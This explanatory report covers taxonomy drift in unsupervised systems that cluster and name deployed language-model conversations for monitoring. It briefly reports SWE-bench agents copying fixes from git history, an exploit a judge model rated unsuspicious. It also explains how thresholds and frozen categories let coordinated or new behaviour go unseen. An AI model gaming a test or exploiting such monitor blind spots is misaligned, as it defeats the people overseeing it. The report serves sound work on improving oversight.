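# Taxonomy drift in automatically learned classification systems

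## How a monitoring system learns its own categories

Taxonomy drift is change over time in the categories that a classification system learned from data. The categories may come to contain different things, change in meaning, or fit new data less well. The systems discussed here monitor language models in deployment, when people outside the laboratory use them through chatbots and AI agents. (An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser.) Software groups similar conversations without a preset list of categories, and a language model names the groups. The resulting taxonomy is a set of named categories, often arranged in a tree, with a rule that assigns each item to one of them. An item can be a whole conversation or one step of an agent's run.

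### Monitoring without a list of known problems

Most monitoring checks each item for a predefined list of problems, using written rules or a language model prompted to act as a judge. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this approach supervised and contrasts it with unsupervised monitoring, in which a system surfaces candidate behaviours without predicting whether any of them is misbehaviour, and a human reviewer then decides which, if any, are problems. The name comes from unsupervised learning, the part of machine learning that looks for structure in data without labels.

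Zhong and colleagues base their argument on an incident with SWE-bench, a test in which an agent must fix a known bug in software. Some agents ran the command `git log`, found the correct fix in the project's stored history and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as unsuspicious. The same model identified the problem after they gave it the report of the exploit. They argue only that a prompt cannot describe a failure nobody has discovered yet, and do not claim that judges will stay unreliable. One example cannot establish how often judges fail in this way.

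A company that runs a chatbot has further reasons to let its monitoring system learn its own categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues' *Clio* (2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude. Tests before release cover only the problems that the testers think of, and users send millions of messages a day, far more than people could read. Some abuse is also invisible in any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. Anthropic's short public account of the system, also cited as *Clio* (2024), calls the approach "bottom-up", in contrast to top-down methods that require knowing in advance what to look for. Anthropic used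 Clio to look for unanticipated problems in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and again in the months before that year's US elections.

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so a single case of extreme misuse will not form a category. Because a behaviour can occur without appearing in any category, Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads, to use alongside other safeguards.

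### Clio's pipeline

A run begins with a sample of conversations. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled the model's outputs at random and kept the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. For others, they sampled conversations directly, which weights them equally. Depending on the method, the later steps can receive a somewhat different mix of conversations from the same week of traffic.

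A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request is. The prompt limits the answer to two sentences and forbids names and other proper nouns, mainly to protect privacy. Next, an embedding model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The pipeline embeds only the answer, so details the answer leaves out cannot separate two conversations. The question also determines which conversations count as similar. Two conversations on tax law will be close together if the question is about topic, but may be far apart if it is about the user's prompting style.

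The grouping itself is the work of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that divides the items into a number of groups, k, which the analyst chooses. As *On the Efficiency of K-Means Clustering* (2020) sets it out, the algorithm looks for the groups S₁ to S_k that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{x \in S_j} x$$

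Here x is the embedding of an item and c_j is the centroid of group j, the average position of the items in it. The formula adds up the squared distance from each item to the centroid of its own group. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from k provisional centroids and alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts each item into the group whose centroid is nearest. The refinement step moves each centroid to the average of the items now in its group. The procedure stops when the centroids no longer move.

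Numbers on a line can stand in for embeddings. In this example, the items are 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 21 and 22, with k = 3 and poorly chosen starting centroids of 1, 2 and 21. The first assignment gives {1}, {2, 3, 11} and {12, 13, 21, 22}, whose averages are 1, 5.33 and 17. The second gives {1, 2, 3}, {11} and {12, 13, 21, 22}, with averages 2, 11 and 17. The third gives {1, 2, 3}, {11, 12, 13} and {21, 22}, with averages 2, 12 and 21.5. After that, the clusters don't change, and their sum of squares is 4.5.

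In this case the algorithm recovered from its bad start, but it does not always do so. Lloyd's algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, but according to *Breathing K-Means* (2020) the quality of the result can vary enormously with the starting centroids. The sum also doesn't show which value of k is right, because the lowest possible sum falls as k grows and reaches zero when every item has its own group. Clio's operators adjust k to the size of the data set, and k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it showing up as a separate cluster.

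After the clusters are formed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet names them. For each cluster, it receives fifty randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and the fifty summaries outside it that are closest to its centroid. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its surroundings. The name is the model's interpretation of a sample, and at this level it doesn't affect membership, which is already determined by distances in the embedding space. In ordinary runs, Clio then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. Safety investigations skip both filters.

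A list of thousands of clusters is hard to use, so Clio arranges them in a tree, from the bottom up. It embeds each cluster's name and description and applies k-means again, this time to form neighbourhoods of about forty clusters, short enough for a model to process at once. For each neighbourhood Claude proposes broader categories, and it then removes duplicates among the proposals from all the neighbourhoods. It assigns every cluster to the parent that fits it best, choosing from a list in random order so that position does not bias the choice. Last, it renames each parent in the light of the children that the parent received. The process repeats for each further level, and the target number of categories shrinks by a constant factor:

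$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 categories at the top and L = 3 levels, the factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories. This target is loose because the prompt lets the model propose between half and one and a half times the number requested. Conversations are assigned to base clusters by distance, but a model assigns each base cluster to a parent by judging whether their names and descriptions match. Rewording one base cluster's name or description could therefore move all of its conversations to another branch.

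Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the result with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. One user asked, in broken English, how to deal with the GPU consumption of a training function while fine-tuning a language model. The summary describes this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption during fine-tuning. The conversation falls into the base cluster *Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation*. That cluster belongs to *Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models*, which is part of the top-level category *Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields*. A question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" falls under the same top-level category, through clusters on philosophy. Two conversations about video games are classified differently,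 with a request for help with a Minecraft character under game development and a question about ranked matches in a Roblox game under media content and entertainment. Each of these placements is defensible, but several others seem defensible too.

Systems that embed, cluster and summarize text existed before Clio, but Clio is an early published design for monitoring a major AI assistant, and its method is still in use. *TraceDance* (2026) applies it to 20,000 sessions of two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with newer models at each stage and k = 20. Other 2026 systems classify single steps of agent runs instead of whole conversations, and in some of them an agent examines, splits and merges the clusters before publishing the taxonomy. Some also replace parts of the method. *CALLIOPE* (2026), for example, doesn't use embeddings.

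### Assigning an item that arrives later

A Clio run sorts a fixed sample. A system that operates continuously also needs a rule for items that arrive after clustering. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for agent runs in which each level of the tree can use one of three such rules.

The rule closest to Clio's design is the nearest centroid. The system embeds each new item and places it in the category with the closest centroid. The stored centroids do not change. In the number example they are 2, 12 and 21.5, so any new item between 7 and 16.75, such as 16, joins the middle group. An item at 400 joins the group at 21.5, although it resembles nothing there. Coverage is the share of items that fall into a specific category rather than a catch-all or no category. Because the rule places every item that has an embedding, complete coverage is not evidence that the categories fit.

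A text pattern matches literal wording, such as the name of a tool or a recurring error message. The system assigns each item to the category of the first pattern that matches, so the order of the patterns matters. Patterns suit agent logs because much of what an agent produces follows templates, but they miss the same behaviour when the wording differs.

When a category has a written definition, a model receives the item along with the names and descriptions of the available categories and picks one. Dar adds the option "None of these" and a minimum confidence level. If the model chooses that option or its confidence is too low, the item stays in the parent category, or remains unassigned if it has matched nothing. Dar treats items that match no text pattern the same way. The wording of the description determines which items belong to a category, unlike in Clio's base clusters, where k-means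 sets the boundaries first and the description only summarizes the result. Dar considers this rule experimental because he has not yet tested it across the whole system.

### Boundaries on a continuum

All of this would be fairly harmless if conversations fell into natural clumps, as the numbers in the example do, because any sensible procedure would find the same clumps and only the names would vary. But Tamkin and colleagues, explaining why they chose k-means, describe the data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", without discrete, well-separated clusters. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface in a space of many dimensions. One can move across it from requests for help with code to requests for an explanation of code to lessons in programming without crossing a gap. K-means divides this surface into neighbourhoods, and they found that it does so surprisingly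 well.

Removing the gaps from the number example shows the consequence. Take the items 1 to 8, evenly spaced, again with k = 3. The divisions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8}; {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7, 8}; and {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} all have a sum of squares of 4.5, and no division into three groups has a lower one. Lloyd's algorithm can stop at any of these three, so whether it groups 3 with 2 or with 4 depends on where it starts. In the earlier example, moving the item 11 into the group {1, 2, 3} would have raised the sum from 4.5 to 63.75.

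The remark about the manifold comes from experience with several clustering methods, not from a measurement. Measurements on two related kinds of data, neither of them conversations, suggest the same thing. *JE-IRT* (2025) applies k-means to embeddings of exam questions, averages each setting over ten random starts, and reports the silhouette score, which compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one. The scores were low for all values of k between 37 and 87, which suggests that the questions do not divide into sharply separate groups. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clusters sentences from a model's written reasoning, using the model's internal activations instead of text embeddings. HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where items are dense and treats the rest as noise, discarded 77.1% of the sentences. The study then used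 k-means, which discards nothing, and obtained 12 clusters. Their overlap with labels for each sentence's function was only 0.131 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), so the study refers to the clusters by number in its quantitative analysis and does not treat them as categories of meaning, whereas a pipeline like Clio's would have given each one a fluent name.

Statisticians have long argued over whether a data set has true clusters at all. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist aims of clustering, where the researcher hopes to discover a structure that exists independently, from constructive aims, where the researcher divides the data for practical reasons whether or not the groups differ in essence. Most of a monitoring taxonomy serves a constructive aim. It divides a continuum into pieces small enough for people to inspect, and many of its boundaries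 are conventions. The division is still not arbitrary, since items deep inside a category resemble one another, and Hennig insists that observation should guide classification. Some clusters probably also reflect a structure that exists independently. When many accounts send requests with the same elaborate prompt structure, as in another abuse campaign that Clio exposed, the requests have a common origin. The finished tree does not distinguish such clusters from divisions made for convenience, because both appear with a name and a count.

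Conventional boundaries can also divide one behaviour among several categories. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour, and that a cluster similar to one in their results may have a different mix of languages. One would expect this with k in the thousands, because k-means lowers its sum by splitting a crowded region into several parts, and the naming prompt then calls for a name that distinguishes each part from its neighbours. The size of a single cluster may therefore understate how common a behaviour is.

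Other pipelines try to remove duplicate categories by merging clusters. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), a language model decides whether similar clusters belong together and writes a new label for each merged cluster. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a model reviews all the cluster labels for one aspect of behaviour at once and reduces them to at most eight categories. Merging removes some of the duplicates, but it requires a model to make another judgment about where a category ends.

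## What counts as taxonomy drift and what does not

Drift in a learned taxonomy can affect a category's contents, meaning or fit. Its contents are the kinds of items it holds, regardless of how many there are. Its meaning is what its name and description lead a reader to expect. Fit is how well items match their categories. It is poor when items have little in common with the rest of their category, or when no category suits them.

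Someone who follows a monitoring system from day to day may look only at the size of each category. In Taxi, for example, Dar lets the user select a category of agent steps and see its daily count or its share of all steps that day. A little notation shows what such a chart leaves out. Let P_t(c) be the share of items in category c during window t, and let P_t(x | c) be the proportion of that category made up of items of kind x. The overall share of kind x is then

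$$P_t(x)=\sum_c P_t(c)\,P_t(x \mid c)$$

The chart plots P_t(c). A change in contents is a change in P_t(x | c), which does not appear on it.

The term "taxonomy drift" has no settled technical definition. In information architecture, or website organization, it means a growing mismatch between a site's categories and its content. This report uses the term in a close sense, but in information architecture human editors usually assign the tags. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) applies it to the reclassification of test items. Reynolds wants drift reported separately for each dimension of a taxonomy, because reclassifying where a text came from, such as an email or a web page, differs from reclassifying whether it works as an instruction. *Taxonomy Maintenance in the Wild over Evolving Scholarly Data* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" for faults in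 the tree itself, such as duplicated branches, which can appear when software merges categories from new research papers into an existing taxonomy. Library scientists call the subject scheme change. *Some Temporal Aspects of Indexing and Classification* (Tennis, Thornton and Filer) distinguishes changes in a scheme's structure, in its wording, and in the texts its classes cover.

### Changes that resemble drift

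Prevalence change is a change in P_t(c) alone. More items arrive in one category and fewer in another, but each category holds the same kinds of items as before and fits them equally well. The chart of shares is designed to show this change, and shows it accurately as long as nothing else has changed.

Concept drift is a term from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict a correct label y from an input X. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define it as any change in the joint distribution of X and y. They call it real concept drift when p(y | X) changes, so that the same input has a different correct label than before. Their example is a program that sorts real estate articles into relevant and irrelevant for a user who is looking for an apartment. If a crisis produces more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes,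 only the shares of the two classes change. But if the user buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, the articles on dwelling houses become irrelevant and those on holiday homes become relevant, although the articles themselves have not changed.

A learned taxonomy has no correct label of this kind, because an item's category is whatever the rule returns. A frozen rule that always gives the same text the same label cannot show real concept drift in its own labels, even after the categories have become useless. The incoming items can still change, but Gama and colleagues leave novelty detection and clustering-based methods out of their survey. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, observe that most authors use "concept drift" broadly for all these changes. They add that without correct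 labels a monitor can track only changes in the distribution of inputs. Such a change is not by itself evidence of taxonomy drift because, by the formula above, P_t(x) also changes when only the shares P_t(c) do.

The monitored model may also change its behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 questions on whether a number is prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March 2023 version to 51.1% in the June version, and the average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. A taxonomy of user requests would not change, since the requests were identical. In a taxonomy of answers, many items would move from a category of worked solutions to one of bare replies, which is a prevalence change if both categories already exist. Behavioural change causes taxonomy drift only when the new behaviour fits no category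 well or alters the mix inside one. Reynolds separates the behaviour of a tested model, the scoring of its outputs and the taxonomy because each can fail independently and needs a different repair.

Finally, changes to the pipeline can cause drift. If an operator replaces the summarizing model, for instance, items can move between categories even though users and the monitored model behave as before. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) describes a parallel in programs that keep learning as data arrive. It uses "criterion drift" for changes that stem from the algorithm's own choices, and notes that they affect learning in the same way as real concept drift, which stems from the data. In a chart of category shares, too, a line can bend the same way whether the traffic or the software changed.

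### Frozen and re-learned taxonomies

An operator can keep a taxonomy fixed as new items arrive or build a new one for each time window. Drift means a worsening fit to new items in the first case and a change in the categories in the second.

Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations*, ran into both problems at Oracle. They built clusters from 90,048 support chats held between April and September 2024, then had to place 400 to 500 new chats a day from October to December. They write that static clusters degrade over time, while reclustering everything breaks continuity and makes issues hard to track. They designed their system to avoid both problems by adding to the existing clusters and splitting only those whose quality has fallen.

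The k-means example with eight numbers shows how the two forms are related. The first window held 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 21 and 22, and the algorithm found groups with centroids 2, 12 and 21.5. Suppose the next window holds 1, 2, 3, 14, 15, 16, 21 and 22. The frozen rule puts 14, 15 and 16 in the middle group, so the group sizes and the chart of shares stay the same. But the sum of squared distances to the stored centroids rises from 4.5 to 31.5. If the operator re-learns the taxonomy, the middle centroid moves to 15 and the sum returns to 4.5, even though the boundaries have moved. An item at 17, which the frozen rule puts in the top group, would then fall in the middle group.

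Freezing a taxonomy hides one form of drift, and re-learning it hides the other. A frozen taxonomy's list of categories cannot change, so an analyst who compares this month's list with last month's will find them identical and may mistake that for stability. A re-learned taxonomy keeps fitting well because the algorithm adapts it to the same items on which the analyst then judges it. The misfit that would have built up in a frozen taxonomy shows up instead as categories that appear, disappear or change boundaries, though some of those differences might have appeared even if the pipeline had run twice on the same data.

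Dar's system lets an operator look for both. It numbers versions of the data and the taxonomy separately, so the operator can sort old agent runs into new categories and new runs into old ones. By default, the system sorts new runs into the current published taxonomy, and Dar warns that an old taxonomy can force a "stale lens" on new data.

### Hard cases

Suppose that a category doubles in size. If the new items are of the same kinds as the old ones, in the same proportions, this is a prevalence change, and an analyst who concludes from a chart of the category's size that the behaviour has become twice as common is right. If the category doubled because the rule put unfamiliar items there when no other category fit them better, this is drift. The chart would look the same in both cases.

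A falling line can mislead in a similar way. *Drift Inspector* (2026) describes a tool that clusters the contributions claimed in research papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers with a claim in the cluster on syntactic parsing (the analysis of sentence structure) fell by 97%, from about 5% to less than 0.2%. A search of the claims still found some on parsing in neighbouring clusters and among the items that the clustering had treated as noise. Most of the decline was probably real, but an analyst who read the line as a measure of all work on parsing would conclude that the topic had almost disappeared.

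The clearest case of drift is a category that keeps its name while its contents change. For example, suppose "coding help" holds 300 of 1,000 items in January, made up of 270 requests for code snippets and 30 long runs in which an agent edits a whole project. In June it again holds 300 of 1,000, but now 60 are snippet requests and 240 are agent runs. The category's share is 30% both times, so an analyst concludes that nothing has changed. A reviewer who still thinks of the category as snippet requests will misjudge what the model is doing in most of these items.

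Whether a shift counts as drift depends on the level of the tree at which the analyst reads it. If "coding help" has one subcategory for snippets and another for agent runs, a shift from one to the other changes the mix within "coding help" but not the contents of either subcategory. A chart of the subcategories therefore shows an ordinary change in prevalence.

One also needs to decide how much change counts as drift. *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a category's name or definition after its membership changes significantly, for example when more than half of its members have been replaced. That works for a collection whose documents stay the same while their assignments change. In a monitoring system, every window brings new items, so all of a category's members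 are replaced each time, and the threshold would have to apply to kinds of items instead. In the invented example, 70% of the category has shifted from one kind to the other.

The Dewey Decimal Classification, a numbering scheme that libraries use to shelve books by subject, contains a real case of one label with two meanings. *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (Tennis, 2012) traces eugenics through the scheme's editions. The subject entered in 1911 as a biological science, and the editors later moved it out of the sciences altogether. They reused its old number, 575.6, for the reproductive parts of plants, so some collections now shelve old books on eugenics with books on plants. The cause differs from that in the coding example, but a count of the books under 575.6 would also combine unrelated subjects.

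When a category keeps the same items but gets a new name, whether this counts as drift depends on how much the meaning changes. Renaming "coding help" to "programming assistance" is not drift, because the contents and the fit stay the same and the meaning barely changes. However, a chart that identifies categories by name will show one behaviour vanishing and another appearing at the same size. If "security testing" becomes "attempts to break into computers", readers will expect something different of the same items, so this is drift in meaning even though no item has moved.

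Tennis and colleagues note that changes in word use leave a scheme's structure intact but may still affect how people index with it. In software, too, a new description can change a category's contents if a model assigns items by reading that description, as in one of Dar's rules.

A category can also split in two. Ji and colleagues call this specialization and treat it as a normal refinement for a category that has become too coarse. It is not drift if the two parts together hold exactly what the old category held and the system keeps a record of the split. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes standard categories for recording how people use AI systems, gives the example of a credit-risk category that splits. The system records the original as the parent of both new categories, so analysts can still add them together and compare the total with earlier counts. Without that record,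 a chart of the counts shows one behaviour disappearing and two new ones emerging. If one part keeps the old name, an analyst will conclude that the old behaviour has declined, although the name now covers only part of what it did and the total for the two parts has not changed.

The last case is a new behaviour that no category describes, which counts as drift in a frozen taxonomy because the categories no longer cover what is happening. How the behaviour appears in a chart depends on the assignment rule. A nearest-centroid rule puts the new items into existing categories, so the analyst concludes that some familiar behaviour is growing. If the rule can leave items unassigned, the unassigned share grows, which gives the analyst a reason to investigate. Pattnayak and colleagues keep unmatched support issues in a pool and ask a language model whether at least ten similar ones can form a meaningful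 cluster, so a new problem has no name until it is common enough.

A re-learned taxonomy may give the new behaviour its own category, in which case the analyst correctly sees it as new. *EvoTaxo* (2026) describes a related approach for Reddit posts, in which the system edits an existing tree and adds branches as new concepts become prominent. Adding the branch repairs the drift, which occurred while the behaviour was already present but the taxonomy had no place for it.

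### Drift without true categories

A sceptic can argue that the categories in a monitoring taxonomy have no correct version to drift from, because many of their boundaries are only conventions. On this view, if no division of the traffic was the correct one in January, a different division in June is no less correct, and calling the change a loss makes no sense.

Tennis gives a practical answer to a version of this worry. He treats the words of a classification scheme as tools for action, and the purpose of a library scheme is to bring documents of the same kind together. He uses the term "collocative integrity" for a scheme's ability to keep doing this as it changes. The test is whether a reader who goes to one shelf finds one kind of book there, regardless of whether eugenics is really a part of biology. Tennis and colleagues also ask who cares about collocative integrity, and they reply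 that the scheme exists to collocate.

Tennis and colleagues have some evidence that people who use classification schemes care about changes to them. In 477 catalogue records of books on eugenics, cataloguers often kept using classes that the Dewey editors had discontinued. Tennis and colleagues think they did this to keep new books near related books already on the shelves, but this motive is inferred from what the cataloguers did. We also can't tell from this case how common the problem is, because Tennis chose eugenics for how much it moved around the scheme and expects a subject like anatomy to change very little.

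Reviewers use a monitoring taxonomy to inspect similar items together, and analysts use it to spot trends by comparing category sizes from month to month. Neither use requires the categories to be true. A reviewer can read a sample of items and judge whether they resemble one another and match the category's name. An analyst can ask whether an item from January would have gone into the same category in June. Failures of fit and comparability are therefore real failures, even if nobody can say what the correct taxonomy would be.

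The amount of drift depends on what the taxonomy is used for as well as on the taxonomy itself. If "coding help" shifts from snippets to agent runs, a team measuring how much of the traffic concerns software can ignore the change because both count, but a safety team measuring how often the model changes files without supervision cannot. Uses can also conflict, since inspection benefits from categories that follow the current data, while measuring trends requires categories that stay fixed. If the safety team begins to care about a distinction it used to ignore, the taxonomy can suddenly fit its purpose less well, even though neither the traffic nor the pipeline has changed.

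## How categories degrade while the system runs

Suppose a monitor has learned two categories, "explain code" and "write code", from 1,000 conversations about software, with 500 in each. The "explain code" items are scattered around a centroid at 0 and the "write code" items around a centroid at 10, and the boundary is halfway between, at 5. Users then start asking the model to find security holes in other people's software. These requests mix explanation with writing, and 250 of them fall at 6.

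What happens to these 250 items, and to the categories around them, depends on the assignment rule and on what the operator updates. Some of the possible outcomes have appeared in working systems, although most of these sort customer-support messages rather than conversations with a language model. The evidence for the others comes from experiments on fixed text collections or from the algorithm's arithmetic alone.

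### Absorption by the nearest category

A frozen nearest-centroid rule assigns all the security requests to "write code", because they are 4 away from that centroid and 6 away from the one for "explain code". The "write code" category grows from 500 items to 750, and a third of its items now don't belong there. Because its name stays the same, someone reading a chart of category sizes would wrongly conclude that people are asking for more code.

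As a category takes in items that fit it poorly, the average distance between its items and its centroid rises. If the original items lie 1 away on average and new items lie 4 away, the average reaches 2 once the new items make up a third of the category. In a real embedding space, an item may also be closest to a category for an irrelevant reason. Dar notes that steps of agent runs can contain long blocks of code that have little to do with the behaviour a taxonomy should capture. Two steps could then be grouped together because their code is similar, even if the agent was doing something different in each.

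The closest thing to a field observation is a 90-day study at Oracle, in which Pattnayak and colleagues added new support issues to existing clusters. Among issues about computing services, cluster quality declined over that period when the clusters weren't repaired. Across all seven service groups, the system split 61 clusters whose items had spread unusually far from the centroid. (One sentence in the appendix gives 46, but the counts in the accompanying table add up to 61.) Data services had the most splits, 15, which the researchers attribute to the rapid growth of Oracle's database and AI products. That is consistent with absorption, since new products bring new kinds of problems. But a split shows only that a category had spread out, not whether the cause was new behaviour or more varied wording of old problems.

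In the computing group at day 30, the silhouette score was 0.53 when similarity to the centroids alone decided where an issue went, and 0.72 when a language model chose among the five nearest clusters and could reject all of them. Part of the gap may come from the model leaving out items that fit poorly, which a pure nearest-centroid rule cannot do. For conversations with a language model, the argument that clusters absorb items that don't fit is based on the nearest-centroid rule itself.

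An existing category can also absorb a new one because their labels are similar. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a system that sorts support tickets at Zendesk, a customer-service software company. A language model reads fifteen tickets at a time, together with the existing labels most similar to them. It gives each ticket an existing label, writes a new one, or marks the ticket as noise. The system then compares every new label with the old ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the closest old label scores above 0.85, the system discards the new label and moves its tickets to the old one.

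In a test on about 110,000 tickets from each of four Zendesk customers, this step removed about 78% of the new labels. It is meant to catch synonyms, and many of the removed labels probably were synonyms, but Oliya and colleagues do not report how many named a separate problem. In the example, this step could merge a label such as "find flaws in code" into "write code", even though the language model had distinguished between them.

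### Growing catch-all categories

An operator can prevent absorption by setting a maximum distance between an item and its category's centroid. With a maximum of 3, the security requests fit no category and go to the catch-all, which gains 250 items, a fifth of all traffic. "Write code" keeps its old contents, and the change is now easy to see because coverage falls.

A weakness of the catch-all category is that its items have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. Suppose it receives 250 security requests and 250 conversations about an unrelated new subject. If the security requests later fall to 100 while the other subject rises to 400, the total is still 500. The category's growth revealed that something was new, but its size doesn't show this later change.

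Large catch-alls do occur in practice. For more than a year before RAILS, Zendesk ran a pipeline that grouped its tickets with HDBSCAN, which leaves items in sparse regions outside every cluster. Oliya and colleagues applied this pipeline to the same four customers' tickets, and for three of them it left 34% to 40% of tickets unplaced. A separate language model classified only 3% to 11% of a smaller sample of those customers' emails as having no real content. Most of the unplaced tickets therefore probably had a topic that the clustering failed to capture.

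These figures give the unplaced share at one time and don't show that it rose during the year, so the growth of the catch-all over long operation is still only an inference from the rule. Growth would not always mean new topics. The Zendesk team saw weaker language models mark tickets as noise because the tickets were not in English. With such a model, a change in the languages customers use could enlarge the catch-all even if the topics stayed the same.

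K-means has no built-in catch-all category, but a cluster with an ordinary name can become one. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a diverse cluster may get an overly broad label that obscures important subtopics. A category called something like "help with various technical tasks" would contain the same mixture as a catch-all, and coverage would still be 100%.

### Names that go stale

Clio's naming model receives only fifty summaries from inside a cluster, and when it named "write code", none of them concerned security holes. If it renamed the category after the frozen rule had added the new items about security holes, about 17 of the fifty sampled summaries would concern them, and the new name would probably reflect that. If the operator never repeats the naming step, the name continues to describe the old traffic. Counts and shares don't show this mismatch, so someone has to compare recent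 items with the name to find it.

Some mismatch between labels and their clusters exists from the start. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a label may not describe every member of its cluster and may overemphasize certain topics. A reviewer who finds in June that a label describes ten out of fifty items poorly can't conclude that it has become outdated without knowing how many it described poorly in January.

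Working systems keep old names in use. Dar's system does this by default when it sorts new agent runs. Oliya and colleagues' system never renames, splits or retires a label, because other products show the topics to users and require them to stay stable. In their test, about 90% of tickets received an existing label. A label from a customer's first week can therefore be applied to new tickets indefinitely. Neither system includes a measurement of how well old names describe new items.

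A category can also keep its name after the behaviour it describes has stopped. In a deployed system, Pattnayak and colleagues labelled clusters that became inactive or lost coherence as deprecated. There were 3 deprecated clusters at day 30, 8 at day 60 and 12 at day 90. Abandoned categories are easier to observe because their disuse is visible in their counts.

A category can stay busy while the work inside it changes. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on the economic use of Claude, sorted conversations by what they produced. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session with the same kind of output contained a single human prompt. If users moved from chat to the agent, the "blog posts" category would change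 from joint writing to almost complete delegation while keeping its label. The report does not show such a change over time, because its categories came from a fixed list and it compared products rather than months.

### Centroids that wander

Instead of freezing the centroids, an operator can let them follow the data. If a category has n items with centroid c, and m new items with average b join it, the updated centroid is

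$$c' = \frac{n\,c + m\,b}{n + m}$$

The new centroid for "write code" is (500 × 10 + 250 × 6) / 750, or 8.67. The boundary lies halfway between it and the "explain code" centroid at 0, so the boundary moves from 5 to 4.33. Any conversation between 4.33 and 5 now switches from "explain code" to "write code", although its text and embedding haven't changed. An analyst would see requests for explanations decline.

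The switch then moves the boundary again. Suppose 30 of the "explain code" items lie in that strip, at 4.6 on average. Once they switch to "write code", the centroid of "write code" drops to 8.51, the centroid of "explain code" moves to −0.29, and the boundary shifts to 4.11. More items may then cross.

Later batches can move the boundary further. Leaving those 30 items aside, another 250 security requests at 6 would bring the "write code" centroid to 8 and the boundary to 4. An analyst who compares each version only with the previous one would see little change, because each step is small, but comparing the latest version with the original would show that the boundary has moved by a full unit. The drift is faster if the operator gives recent data more weight. If each update averages the old centroid with the mean of the latest batch, three batches of security requests would take the centroid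 from 10 to 8, 7 and then 6.5, which is close to the security requests and far from the requests the category was named for.

Moving centroids can turn even a harmless change in prevalence into drift. If 250 extra requests arrive at 12 instead of the security requests, all of a kind that "write code" already contained, the centroid rises to 10.67 and the boundary to 5.33, so some "write code" items switch to "explain code".

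Routine changes in traffic can be large enough to shift category boundaries. Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A monitor that updated its centroids every day could therefore shift its boundaries on Saturday and shift them back on Monday. Traffic also changes around specific dates. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, clusters of tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

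All of this follows from the algorithm. Pattnayak and colleagues tracked how far items lay from their centroids, but did not report how far the centroids moved. A related worry is that a taxonomy built gradually depends on the order in which items arrive. Oliya and colleagues shuffled the items in six public test collections and compared the resulting groupings with reference labels using normalized mutual information, which here runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 100 for identical ones. The scores typically varied by less than 1 point and by about 3 at most.

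That is mildly reassuring, but RAILS has no centroids that could drift. Shuffling also spreads every topic evenly across the run, whereas in live traffic a new behaviour arrives after other behaviour has already shaped the categories.

### Minimum sizes that hide a behaviour

Suppose the operator re-learns the taxonomy with k = 3. The security requests now form their own cluster of roughly 250 items, centred near 6. If the system shows only clusters of 300 or more items, it discards this one. A behaviour that grew by 50 items a month would stay hidden for five months, then appear in the sixth with 300 items. Analysts would mistake this slow growth for a sudden outbreak. The sign is a category whose first recorded count is far above zero, typically at or just above the minimum.

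Clio's general analyses apply minimums of this kind, but Tamkin and colleagues drop them in safety runs, where a small number of authorized staff need to find accounts that violate Anthropic's policies and act against them. The safety team could therefore see a cluster that is missing from a general report on how people use Claude. Even without the minimums, a rare behaviour may stay hidden if k-means does not separate it from its neighbours.

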